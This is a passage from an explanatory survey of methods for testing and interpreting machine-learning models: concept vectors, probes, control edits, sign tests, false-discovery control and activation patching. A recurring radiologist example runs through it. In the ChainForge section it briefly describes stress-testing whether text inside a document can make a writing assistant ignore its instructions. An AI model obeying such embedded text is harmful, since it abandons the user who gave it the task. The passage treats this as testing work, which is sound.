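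ICON is only a partial solution. In simulated pictures with known answers, its errors at two internal layers were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives, on a scale where 0 is a perfect result and 1 is complete disagreement. ICON also assigns any variation that concepts share to the one that contributes most, which may be the wrong one. It can separate the marker from the hospital only if someone has recorded the hospital for each X-ray.

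A simpler remedy is to match the images. The radiologist could choose marked and unmarked X-rays from the same hospital, department and machine, with the same number of pneumonia cases in each set. If her emergency department marks every X-ray, it has no unmarked X-rays to compare. No calculation on the existing images can replace them, so someone would have to create them by editing.

### Layers and positions

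TCAV scores also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs from different layers consistent if, for every image, moving the activations along the earlier CAV and then running the layers in between gives the same result as moving the later layer's activations along the later CAV. They proved that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier CAV.

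Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, many layers replace negative numbers with zero. Raising an activation by 1 then changes the result from 2 to 3 if the activation was 2, but leaves the result at 0 if it was −3, so no single arrow in the later layer can reproduce both effects.

The layers agree more often than not on whether a concept raises or lowers the class score. But for 14% of the concept and class pairs in a network trained on photographs, and 23% in Elements, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority. In the melanoma network, the concept "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, although the two CAVs were almost equally accurate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend making CAVs for several layers. If an interface shows only one layer, the user's conclusion may depend on which layer the developer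 chose.

A CAV can also be tied to a position in the picture. A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, so each activation in its scanning layers belongs to a particular region. Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of the part of the CAV belonging to each region. A region where this length is close to zero adds almost nothing to the sensitivity S. When all the example stripes were on the left, the left part of the CAV was long. For a network that had to recognise "striped triangles on the left", stripes on the left scored high, while stripes on the right often made no significant difference.

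In the melanoma images, the CAV for "dark borders" was strong mainly along the top edge. The team randomly flipped the example images to remove this bias, which made the CAVs more accurate but left much of the imbalance. Flipping would not work for the radiologist, because it reverses the letter on the marker and moves the heart to the other side of the chest.

A map of the CAV's strength would still help her. If the CAV represents the marker, it should be strongest in the upper corner. If it is equally strong over the whole X-ray, it probably reflects grain, posture or the hospital. Even a map that is strongest in the upper corner would not show that her result holds at hospitals that place the marker lower down. The maps also become less distinct in later layers, and Nicolson and colleagues could not use them for transformers, another common type of network.

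### Concepts that are hard to learn or recognise

When an interface explains "bedroom" by "bed", the network may not have recognised the bed first, though users naturally assume it did. To examine this assumption, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above pictures without it, and adjusted the scores for how rare each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a widely used probe dataset, and 37.5% for the scene classes that these concepts are used to explain. In a dataset of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

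For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five most important concepts in its explanation all scored lower, ranging from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door, with shower at 18.8% and bathtub at 11.1%. A network that detects bathrooms better than bathtubs probably doesn't depend on finding the bathtub first. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as a necessary condition for a correct explanation and advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That may be too strict, since a network could combine several unreliable clues, including a poor bathtub detector, into a reliable answer.

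The rule would also exclude many concepts doctors care about. In the melanoma study, CAVs were 80–90% accurate for artefacts such as rulers and dark corners, but much less accurate for medical signs. If the radiologist compares the marker with "fluid in the lung", the marker may give the more stable result just because it is easier to detect.

People have limits too. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed ten photographs to each of 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers marked the concepts they saw from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and the software then worked out which of four scene classes their answers pointed to. Others saw no concepts and guessed the network's answer from ten example pictures for each class.

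| What workers saw | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct prediction of the network's answer | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The advantage of the concept lists over plain examples is small, and results varied widely between workers. The comparison also favoured the lists, because the researchers used only photographs for which a perfectly completed list would have given the right answer. When asked how many concepts they wanted, 82% of the workers chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend at most 32. ConceptExplainer's map has far more, with 1,211 concepts, although its users look at only a few at a time.

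The workers' mistakes matter even to someone testing a single concept, because people also label the probe datasets. If annotators miss a quarter of the markers, some of the "unmarked" X-rays will contain markers, and the CAV will represent the markers that are easy to notice.

### Information that is present but unused

Suppose the radiologist's images are well matched and the probe detects the marker on new X-rays. The probe may still have learned to work out the marker itself, rather than reading information the network had already organised. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language network called ELMo. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict a random category assigned to each word in the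 vocabulary, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of language connects a word with its category, so a probe has to memorise the categories word by word.

A linear probe was right for 97.2% of the real categories and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network was right for 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two accuracies *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. The neural network's high accuracy on the real categories is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since it did almost as well on the random ones.

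*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to this reasoning. It tested a probe that reached 74.48% on random categories, although other experiments had suggested that the probe was highly selective. The activations contain each word's identity, which a probe can use to learn random categories. A high score on the control task may therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe.

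Researchers can adapt the control to a specific suspicion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes detected only how far along a language model was in its written reasoning, which was possible because the outcome they had to predict was more common at early positions. The researchers shuffled the outcomes among states at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 original probes did better than their shuffled versions, so they had detected more than position.

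The engineer could do the same with hospitals by shuffling the labels "marker" and "random" among X-rays from the same hospital. In the example with ten hospitals, 55 X-rays come from the radiologist's hospital, and 50 of them would still be labelled "marker" after shuffling. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would still be right for 95 of the 100 images. If the original classifier is no more accurate than that, there is no evidence that it detects the marker.

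Control tasks cannot show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues' probes found tense in networks that had no need for it. Memorised words can't explain this result, because the researchers kept the words that determine the answer separate between the probe's training and test sentences. In a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded properties well above chance even when the properties were random noise with respect to the task.

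The skin-cancer networks of Rane and colleagues suggest how a probe can measure a different concept from the one the user meant. One network had learned to use the microscope lens as a cue for melanoma, and another had never seen the lens in training. The early layers of both encoded the lens, in the second network's case because it was in the test pictures, so a probe there could not have told the two networks apart. The second network's later layers filtered the lens out, while in the first it remained prominent all the way to the output.

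Even at the last layer, information can be present without determining the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a language model chose the wrong value from several competing ones. A probe on the final layer recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times as often as chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down the activations of the language model Gemma 2 into components. Those that mattered most to a probe for truthfulness overlapped by only about 12% with those that affected the model's answers. Removing components that mattered to both changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe. This was one probe on one model, but it shows that a probe can give weight to components the model hardly uses.

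TCAV offers some protection, since S would be close to zero if the CAV pointed only towards a marker the network doesn't use. But the TCAV score ignores the size of S, so it can be high even if the CAV points only slightly towards something the network does use. Experiments that change activations and rerun the rest of the network, such as activation patching and steering, test more directly whether the network uses the marker.

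### When the network has no category for "marker"

The network may not have a concept that matches the user's word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In one of their examples, the Go program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that surprised experts and may have reflected a pattern no human player had a name for. In another, researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem shared, such as whether a text is positive or negative, would differ on closer inspection.

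They therefore propose new words for machine concepts. As a demonstration, they added a word to the language model Gemma's vocabulary and trained it to stand for whatever Gemma itself rated as a good answer. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

The person who chooses the example images also names the CAV. Even if the network responds to any bright object near the edge of an image, the engineer can train a CAV on marker images and call it "marker". The radiologist and other readers will likely then wrongly assume that the network distinguishes markers from heart monitor wires.

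The best reply is that people can combine the words they already have. Any radiologist understands "bright object near the edge of the X-ray" and could collect examples of it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that every machine concept may have a description, though it could be long and cumbersome. They argue that short words are easier to reuse and combine, but that concerns convenience rather than what people can understand. Their own experiment partly supports the reply, since they used ordinary English to describe one of Gemma's "good" answers as effusive and rich in language. Still, someone has to think of the right description, and the radiologist may never consider wires.

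### Checks the software could run by itself

The radiologist can't be expected to think of all these problems, but an interface could check for many of them automatically. X-ray files usually record the hospital, the machine and the date. As soon as she uploads her images, the software could compare the two sets and warn her that all fifty marked X-rays come from one hospital, while only five of the random ones do. It could also compare the number of pneumonia cases, then search the archive for better-matched X-rays, all without running the network.

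The engineer's system could retrain the CAV with labels shuffled within each hospital, with different comparison images, and at several layers. It could also split the radiologist's examples in half and train a CAV on each half. The vendor could prepare CAVs for common nuisances, such as hospital, portable machine and posture. If the CAV from one half is closer to the "portable machine" CAV than to the CAV from the other half, the software should not present it as a marker CAV. A map of where the CAV is strongest would let the radiologist check the position herself.

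The wording of the result also matters. "Marker: 0.82" makes it easy for her to forget which pictures she used. "Emergency X-rays with a marker, compared with X-rays from all hospitals: 0.82" is longer but describes what the engineer measured. If the archive has no unmarked X-rays from her department, the software should report that it can't separate the marker from the department, and show no score for "marker".

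These checks work only for recorded properties. If the technicians who place the marker most carefully also position patients differently, and no one recorded the difference, the images can pass every check and the CAV may still represent the patient's position.

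## Testing by changing the input, and how many trials it takes

When the radiologist erases only the marker from an X-ray, the patient's position, the hospital, the machine and the diagnosis all stay the same. The original and the edited X-ray are a *minimal pair*, two inputs that differ only in the property under test. If their scores differ, the difference can't be due to anything they share, including properties that nobody recorded. The comparison tests only the behavioural hypothesis, so the radiologist can run it without the engineer.

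### The control edit

An edit can change the score for reasons that have nothing to do with the marker. Even if she fills the gap with the surrounding background instead of painting a black square, the patch may be smoother than the rest of the X-ray, and the network may react to that. She also picked these X-rays because their scores seemed too high, and some of those scores probably depend on accidental details of the image. Almost any edit will disturb some of these details, so the score is more likely to fall than to rise, whatever she erases.

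She therefore needs a *control edit*, a change of the same kind and size somewhere else in the same X-ray. Suppose erasing the marker lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.70. If erasing a patch of the same size in the opposite corner lowers it from 0.91 to 0.72, the marker accounts for almost none of the fall. If the control edit leaves the score at 0.90, the marker accounts for nearly all of it.

An empty corner is a weak control because replacing dark background with dark background changes very few pixels. A piece of heart monitor wire outside the chest is a better match, since it is about as bright as the marker and has as little to do with pneumonia. But if the network responds to any bright object near the edge, erasing the wire will lower the score as much as erasing the marker. She can check for this by using both controls. If erasing the marker and erasing the wire each lower the score,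 but erasing the empty corner does not, that would suggest that bright objects matter, whatever they are. Users may need software to prompt them for such controls, because people tend to prefer positive tests, in which their hypothesis predicts that the effect will appear.

She can also make the opposite edit and paste a marker into X-rays from the outpatient clinic, then paste a blank patch into the same X-rays as a control. This helps if the grain of the emergency X-rays keeps their scores high even without the marker. The clinic's X-rays have neither the grain nor the marker, so the marker's effect is more likely to show.

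### How many pairs are enough

The classifier gives the same picture the same score every time, so repeating one pair adds no information. The radiologist needs X-rays from different patients. For each X-ray, she records a "drop" if the version without the marker scores lower than the version with the control edit. If the marker makes no difference, and the two edits are otherwise equally disruptive, a drop is as likely as a rise. The *sign test* calculates how often a fair coin would give at least as many heads as she has drops.

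If she tests ten X-rays and the classifier ignores the marker, she would still find seven or more drops about one time in six. Ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 120 have seven heads, 45 have eight, 10 have nine and one has ten. The chance of seven or more heads is therefore 176/1,024, or about 0.17.

The share of drops is 70% in every row of the table below, but the evidence gets much stronger as the number of pairs grows. The last column gives the chance of a significant result if erasing the marker really causes a drop in 70% of such X-rays.

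| Pairs | Drops observed | One-sided p | Drops needed for p below 0.05 | Chance of getting that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.17 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.058 | 15 | 42% |
| 50 | 35 | 0.003 | 32 | 86% |

With ten pairs, she would miss a real effect of this size 85% of the time, so a negative result would be very weak evidence that there is no effect. Stronger effects can be detected with fewer pairs. If erasing the marker caused a drop in 90% of X-rays, she would detect the effect with ten pairs about three times in four.

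These p-values are one-sided because she predicted a drop before she started. If she would also have reported a rise as a discovery, she has to double them, which gives 0.115 for 14 of 20 and 0.007 for 35 of 50. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. The model may respond the same way to ten X-rays of the same patient, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

Like the TCAV score, the sign test does not measure the size of the effect. She should also report the typical drop, since 35 drops of 0.001 would hardly matter to a patient.

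If the product shows only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", most pairs will be ties, which the sign test leaves out. Suppose both versions get the same label for 44 of her 50 X-rays. If removing the marker changes the label to "no pneumonia" for all of the other six, and the control edit doesn't, the p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. Five such X-rays with none in the other direction would also be enough (0.031), but four would not (0.063).

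Testing repeatedly while adding pairs makes a false finding more likely. If she runs the test after every ten pairs, up to fifty, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, she has about an 8% chance of a false finding when the classifier ignores the marker. With a single test after fifty pairs, the chance is about 3%. She can avoid the added risk by fixing the number of pairs in advance, along with a rule for choosing them, such as the first fifty marked X-rays taken in March.

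### Changing a value or a waveform

Tools for this kind of test differ mainly in what they let a user change. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents a Google program for testing a model without access to its internal workings. In one example, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user selects a person, changes a value such as age or capital gains, and runs the model again. Each change creates a minimal pair without the user having to write code.

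The tool can also find the *closest counterfactual*, the most similar person in the data for whom the model gives a different answer. Comparing the two people can suggest a hypothesis, but they may differ in several ways, so they aren't necessarily a minimal pair. The user still has to change one value at a time to find out which difference matters.

Wexler and colleagues originally wanted their tool to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. After trying it with a variety of people, they found that its actual audience was more technical, because users have to supply a trained model and a dataset. They narrowed their target group to people with some experience of machine learning, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers. Their internal study followed four teams and eight individuals at the company who were already building models. The participants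 set the tool up with their own models, explored while thinking aloud, and used it at work for two to three weeks. Five newcomers to machine learning brought their own data to an outside workshop, and more than 70 people from the local data science community attended another at Harvard. The graphical interface let users analyze a model without programming, but the radiologist still could not use the tool, because she has neither the vendor's model nor its data.

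Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built an editor for doctors. The model classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal or one of three abnormal types. With a cardiologist's advice, the team chose four edits that make sense to a physician: amplify, dampen, stretch and compress. Users can apply them to the whole beat or a selected part. The interface then shows the 50 beats in the training data that the model treats as most similar, coloured by type, so users can see whether an edit moves the beat towards another type.

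The team recruited 11 physicians and three medical students. Each participant judged 12 beats with each of three interfaces, and the model had misclassified four of each 12. One interface highlighted the parts of the beat that mattered most to the prediction, another showed the similar beats, and a third added the editor. The first two came in random order and the editor always came last.

| Model's classification | Highlighted parts | Similar beats | Similar beats and editor |
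|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% agreed | 70% agreed | 67% agreed |
| Incorrect | 73% agreed | 48% agreed | 50% agreed |

Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see similar beats. The editor didn't improve these figures further, although the study was small and the fixed order makes the comparison less certain. Ten of the 14 participants used the editor to test hypotheses about the model. Others sometimes couldn't think of anything to test, especially the medical students, who often felt they didn't know enough but that a more experienced doctor would.

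One participant's test shows why a control edit matters. The model had classified a narrow beat as ventricular ectopic, a type of abnormal beat. The participant suspected that the model was responding to the narrowness and predicted that it would classify the beat as normal if the beat were stretched. It did, which made the participant more confident in both the model's reasoning and its answer. But about 89% of the training beats were normal, and Suresh and colleagues report that some edits that participants expected to produce an abnormal classification moved it towards normal instead. Compressing or dampening the beat might therefore have had the same effect as stretching it.

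Even with a good control, the test could only have shown that the model responds to width. Whether it should is a medical question, and the participants disagreed about it. Another participant expected the main spike of a ventricular ectopic beat to be broad.

Six participants applied several small edits to see how easily the answer changed, which is close to running a control. One saw a beat switch quickly from one type to another and began to doubt that the model could tell the two types apart. An interface could automate this by running all four edits whenever the user runs one and showing the results side by side.

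### Searching for groups of failures

Users sometimes suspect a problem with a whole type of picture, such as stop signs covered in snow, and snow is harder to erase from a photograph than a marker is. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool for such cases. It starts from a description in words, retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion, and runs the model on them. The user marks some of the answers as right or wrong, and AdaVision looks for more pictures that resemble the failures. A language model also suggests further descriptions to try.

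Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had all taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Each participant did one round with the full tool and one with a version that searched only by the description. They had 15 to 20 minutes per round to find types of picture that a strong model often failed on. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve participants found at least two distinct problems with it, compared with one using the simpler version. Participants also rated the task as easier with the full tool, at 3.05 instead of 4.10 on a five-point difficulty scale.

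They found that an image classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves and witches' hats with cauldrons, and gave those answers even when no microwave or cauldron was present. However, the pictures are not minimal pairs. Kitchens with a countertop also have tiles, cupboards and a certain kind of light, and any of these could have led the classifier to answer "microwave".

The failures that a user collects are also a poor measure of how often the model fails, because AdaVision deliberately looks for more of them. Gao and colleagues therefore retested 30 descriptions, some from the user study and some from sessions that one of the researchers ran, on 50 new pictures each. The classifier failed on 28% of these pictures, compared with 1.3% for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". An automatic method, which groups a model's known errors and writes a caption for each group,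 produced descriptions with failure rates of only 7% to 9%. Its caption about a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, for example, fitted the errors it came from, but the model failed on just 10% of new pictures that matched it.

The radiologist couldn't use this collection, because it contains ordinary web pictures, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may not suit medical images. But she could borrow the last step. If she notices the marker in ten X-rays with high scores, she needs to test her hypothesis on other X-rays, because she formed it from those ten.

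### Changing the wording of a prompt

A language model's input is a written prompt, which is easy to change. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) describes a free visual tool in which a user writes a prompt with blanks and lists the words or texts to put into them. The tool sends every combination to every model the user selects. One interviewee audited models for gender bias. A user can test for this by leaving a blank for the gender and keeping the rest of the prompt the same, which produces minimal pairs.

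A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeating a prompt is useful, whereas repeating an input to the X-ray classifier isn't. ChainForge lets the user set the number of responses per prompt. In one example, a developer wants to know whether text in a document can make a writing assistant ignore its instructions. She combines three instructions with four such texts and asks each of four models for three responses to each combination, which gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144 responses. The repeated responses show how stable a model's answer to a prompt is, but her conclusion about documents in general still rests on four texts.

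Arawjo and colleagues invited 21 people to their lab for 75 minutes each. Most had a background in computing, engineering or natural science, and two had no programming experience. They first chose between three models for making an e-mail sound more professional. They all saw the same responses and had the same two written criteria, but eight chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. They noticed similar things about the models' styles but valued them differently. This is a good reason to decide what will count as a success before running a test.

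The participants then investigated a question of their own, with a researcher present to help. Nine looked for biases or tested a model's limits. About half of the 21 never got beyond trying a few prompts, reading the answers and changing the prompts, which was especially common among people with little experience. More experienced users moved on to scoring the responses automatically, although some of them found it hard to extend a test. For example, one expert programmer built a complete evaluation but ran it on only one prompt.

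Fifteen participants said the session had affected their understanding of AI, but we can't tell from this whether their new understanding was correct. The team also interviewed eight people who had already used ChainForge or its code in their own work. One had decided that language models weren't reliable enough to clean up a table of data. The interviewees had found the tool themselves and had real problems to solve, so they probably had more patience for systematic tests than a typical end user.

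### When one question becomes twenty

When a tool makes tests easy to run, a user can run many of them, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive. Suppose the radiologist tests the marker and nineteen other features of the X-ray, and the classifier uses none of them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If she tells her colleagues only about a positive result, they can't know how many other tests came out negative. In a public audit, where many people test one deployed system, even the testers may not know how many tests were run in total.

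The Bonferroni correction would divide her limit of 0.05 by 20, giving 0.0025. Her 35 drops in 50 pairs, with a p-value of 0.0033, would no longer pass, but 36 drops would. The correction limits the chance of making even one false claim, but she will miss more real effects. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, a 2016 paper, describes such corrections as too pessimistic for interactive use and recommends controlling the share of false findings instead. It also proposes that the software attach a default hypothesis to each of the user's actions, so that it can count the tests without asking the user to state each one.

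Looking at a chart can be a comparison too, because people compare it with a pattern they have in mind. The more charts they look at, the more likely it is that noise will match the pattern. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) asked people to explore artificial datasets and report what they noticed. The researchers had created the data, so they knew which patterns were real and found that over 60% of the reported insights were false.

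Zgraggen and colleagues then tried two remedies, which worked about equally well. One was to check the insights on a second dataset. The other was to use statistical tests that accounted for all the comparisons a person had made by eye, including those that had led to no insight. The second is hard to build into an interface, because software can record the charts a user opened but not the patterns she looked for and dismissed.

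The 60% figure comes from exploring data, not from testing a model, and it may not be typical even there. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and Insights* that the problem's extent probably depends on people's incentives and on how charts show uncertainty. In their experiment, participants were paid according to the quality of their decisions, so those who made many comparisons did better if they were cautious. A radiologist who has to put her name to a complaint might also be more careful than someone who is just looking around.

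Standard corrections also assume that someone fixed the list of tests before seeing the data, a limitation that *VizRec* (2018) points out in connection with software that recommends charts. People exploring data instead choose each test based on what the last one showed. According to the paper, the simplest and safest remedy is to test each finding on data that played no part in the search, as Gao and colleagues did with new pictures. But data are often scarce, and setting some aside for every possible test leaves less to explore.

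Someone who runs several tests also has to interpret the results together. HypoML, a tool by Wang, Alexander and colleagues (2020), helps developers do this. The developer trains two models, one with extra information about a concept and one with random noise in its place, and tests each with and without the information. This gives four sets of results, which can be compared in six pairs. HypoML runs a t-test on each pair and uses logical rules to classify 12 hypotheses as confirmed, rejected or unproven. One hypothesis is that the extra information is useful, and another is that the ordinary model has already learned the concept.

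An end user can't train two models, but the three verdicts would suit her. "Unproven" is the right description of 14 drops in 20 pairs, which a product with only two verdicts might report as "no effect". HypoML also lets users change the p-value limit and see the verdicts update. This would be risky in a tool for end users, because the radiologist could raise the limit until the tool confirmed that "the classifier uses the marker".

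### Limiting the share of false findings

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported. If a user reports ten findings and one is false, the share in that report is 0.1. If she reports nothing, the share counts as 0. Controlling the FDR at 0.1 keeps the average share over many such reports at or below 0.1, though a particular report can have a higher share.

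Automated searches can have very high false discovery rates. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. A pattern might be that a model asked for pictures of cats in kitchens draws orange cats less than 40% of the time. On average, between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by the existing methods they tested were false, depending on the method. They warn that such systems may treat individual examples as evidence of a general pattern.

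The first remedy splits the query budget in half. The language model uses one half to search for patterns. The other half is used for new queries that test each proposed pattern, and a procedure called eBH is then used to select which patterns to report. This brought the FDR down to about the target of 0.1, but it reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same total budget.

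eBH measures evidence in *e-values*. An e-value is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. One can think of it as the result of a bet. The radiologist starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the marker makes no difference. If that claim is true, she can't expect to make money, so ending up with $60 is strong evidence against it.

She can convert a p-value into an e-value with a formula that Madras and colleagues also use, E = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that she chooses beforehand. With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 0.5 divided by the square root of p, so her 35 drops in 50 pairs give an e-value of about 8.7.

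To apply eBH, she lists the e-values from largest to smallest. If she has tested K hypotheses and wants an FDR of at most α, she looks for the largest k for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

and accepts the k hypotheses at the top of the list. With ten hypotheses and a target of 0.1, the k-th largest e-value has to be at least 100/k. Suppose the two largest are 60 and 55 and the others are close to 1. An e-value of 60 would fail alone, because a single finding needs 100. But for two findings the second largest has to reach only 50, and it is 55, so she can accept both.

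A second finding can make the first acceptable because the FDR concerns the share of findings that are false. A false finding is the whole of a list of one but only half of a list of two, so the evidence for it can be half as strong. In general, a false finding on a list of k adds 1/k to the false share. To get on the list, its e-value must be at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/K times its e-value. Since the e-value of a false hypothesis averages at most 1, each false hypothesis adds at most α/K to the FDR, and K of them add at most α. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, which is useful when a user's hypotheses overlap, as "marker" and "bright object near the edge" do.

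This protection makes the standard strict. With ten hypotheses, the radiologist's 8.7 would fail even if all ten had the same e-value, because a list of ten requires e-values of at least 10. With this formula, she would need 39 drops in 50 pairs, an e-value of about 74, to get above 60. Madras and colleagues use a version of eBH that multiplies the e-values by a factor of at least 1 where the mathematics allows, so the loss can be smaller in practice.

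In return, e-values let her continue a test after seeing the result, by testing another fifty X-rays and multiplying the two e-values. A second batch with 35 drops would bring the combined e-value to about 76. A batch with a p-value of 0.5 would multiply her e-value by 0.71, so adding data can also weaken her evidence.

### From automated search to a person

eBH needs an upper limit on the number of hypotheses before the search starts, and a generous limit is costly. If the radiologist had allowed for twenty hypotheses and tested only ten, two findings would need e-values of at least 100, and her 60 and 55 would both fail. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. In their experiments, it made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

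DISCO can do this because it restricts the search. It stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence passes a preset level, or after a fixed number of rounds. It may choose the next test using the earlier inputs and which of a few broad ranges the evidence for each hypothesis falls into, but no other information from the model's answers.

The experiments used automated searches, not human users, so they don't show that people would make fewer false claims with such a system. Parts of it would still carry over to an interface for the radiologist. The software could let her try anything she likes on one set of X-rays and then test her chosen hypotheses on another set she hasn't seen. It could count every hypothesis she sends for testing, including those she gives up on, and apply eBH to the whole list. She would never have to see an e-value, because the screen could show "supported" or "not supported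 yet", along with how many more X-rays might settle the matter.

DISCO's restrictions would be harder to impose on a person. The radiologist sees every score and picture as she works, far more than a broad range, so the guarantee would no longer hold if she could extend the count as she went along. The interface would have to hide the individual scores during testing or ask her at the start how many hypotheses she wants to test. It would also have to restart the test if the vendor updated the classifier halfway through, because the earlier pairs would apply to a different model.

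She would need 1,000 edited images to test ten hypotheses on fifty X-rays each, because every X-ray needs a test edit and a control edit. The interface would have to make the edits and run the classifier for her, and she would have to check a sample to make sure the software had erased the marker and nothing else.

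## Letting non-experts look inside language models

A user can test whether a language model's answer depends on a particular word in the prompt by changing that word. This tests a behavioural hypothesis, but it doesn't show what the model computed from the word before answering. Several recent interfaces let people without training in machine learning examine that computation. Some display activations in a readable form, which can test an encoding hypothesis. Others let users change the activations and rerun the rest of the model, which can test a use hypothesis. Users can also question the model about itself, or question a second model that receives the first one's activations. Although these answers are easy to get, they are difficult to check and are at best evidence of encoding.

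Most commercial chatbots don't expose their activations, so a user who suspects that one is biased can usually look only inside a different model.

### Reading activations as words

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes new activations for every token, using the tokens before it but not those after it. A final step converts the last layer's activations into a probability for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the model uses these probabilities to select the next token of its answer.

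A language model's final step converts the output of its last layer into a score for each possible next token. The *logit lens* applies this step to an earlier layer, showing which tokens the model would favour if it had to stop there. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) puts the technique into a browser interface for people with no background in machine-learning research. The user types a prompt and gets a grid with one row per token and one column per layer. Each cell shows the top-ranked token at that point, and clicking it opens a longer list. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

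This supports the encoding hypothesis that the model has connected the landmark with France by layer 20. It doesn't show that the answer depends on that connection, because later layers may overwrite it. A missing word is only weak evidence that the model hasn't made the connection, because the final step is suited to the last layer, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that it can't convert. The lens also works only for concepts that a single token can express, such as "France" but not "the user is probably a beginner".

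### Patching the Colosseum

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. In PatchLens, the user does this by dragging a cell from one grid onto another. The main example uses three runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um". The user drags the layer-20 cell for "Tower" onto the layer-20 cell for "um", which replaces the activations at the end of "Colosseum" with those from the end of "Eiffel Tower". In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again with the copied activations in that cell, and they feed into the later layers. The model now answers "Paris".

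The result is evidence for a use hypothesis, since the later layers must have used the copied activations to produce the new answer. A random disturbance might spoil the answer, but it would be unlikely to change "Rome" to "Paris". A user could check further by patching from a prompt about the Trevi Fountain, which should leave the answer at "Rome".

The conclusion applies to one layer, one position and one pair of prompts. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same cell would matter for other landmarks. Researchers repeat such a patch across many layers, positions and prompt pairs before they generalise.

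Lincroft and colleagues also write that the patch shows the answer depended on the tokens the user had read in the cell. This claim is slightly too strong, because the user has read only a short list of words, while dragging the cell replaces every activation at that point. Something in those activations carried the information about the city, but it may not be what the lens displayed as "France".

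A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The information may be at another position, or the model may already have used the landmark in processing later words, in layers before the patched one. A newcomer can't easily distinguish either case from a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

### What newcomers did with these tools

Before building PatchLens, the team held a workshop on the logit lens with 13 philosophy graduate students. The students followed a tutorial in a programming notebook and then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of something interesting.

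One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, and entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student couldn't see how to draw a firm conclusion about the model's general behaviour from this result.

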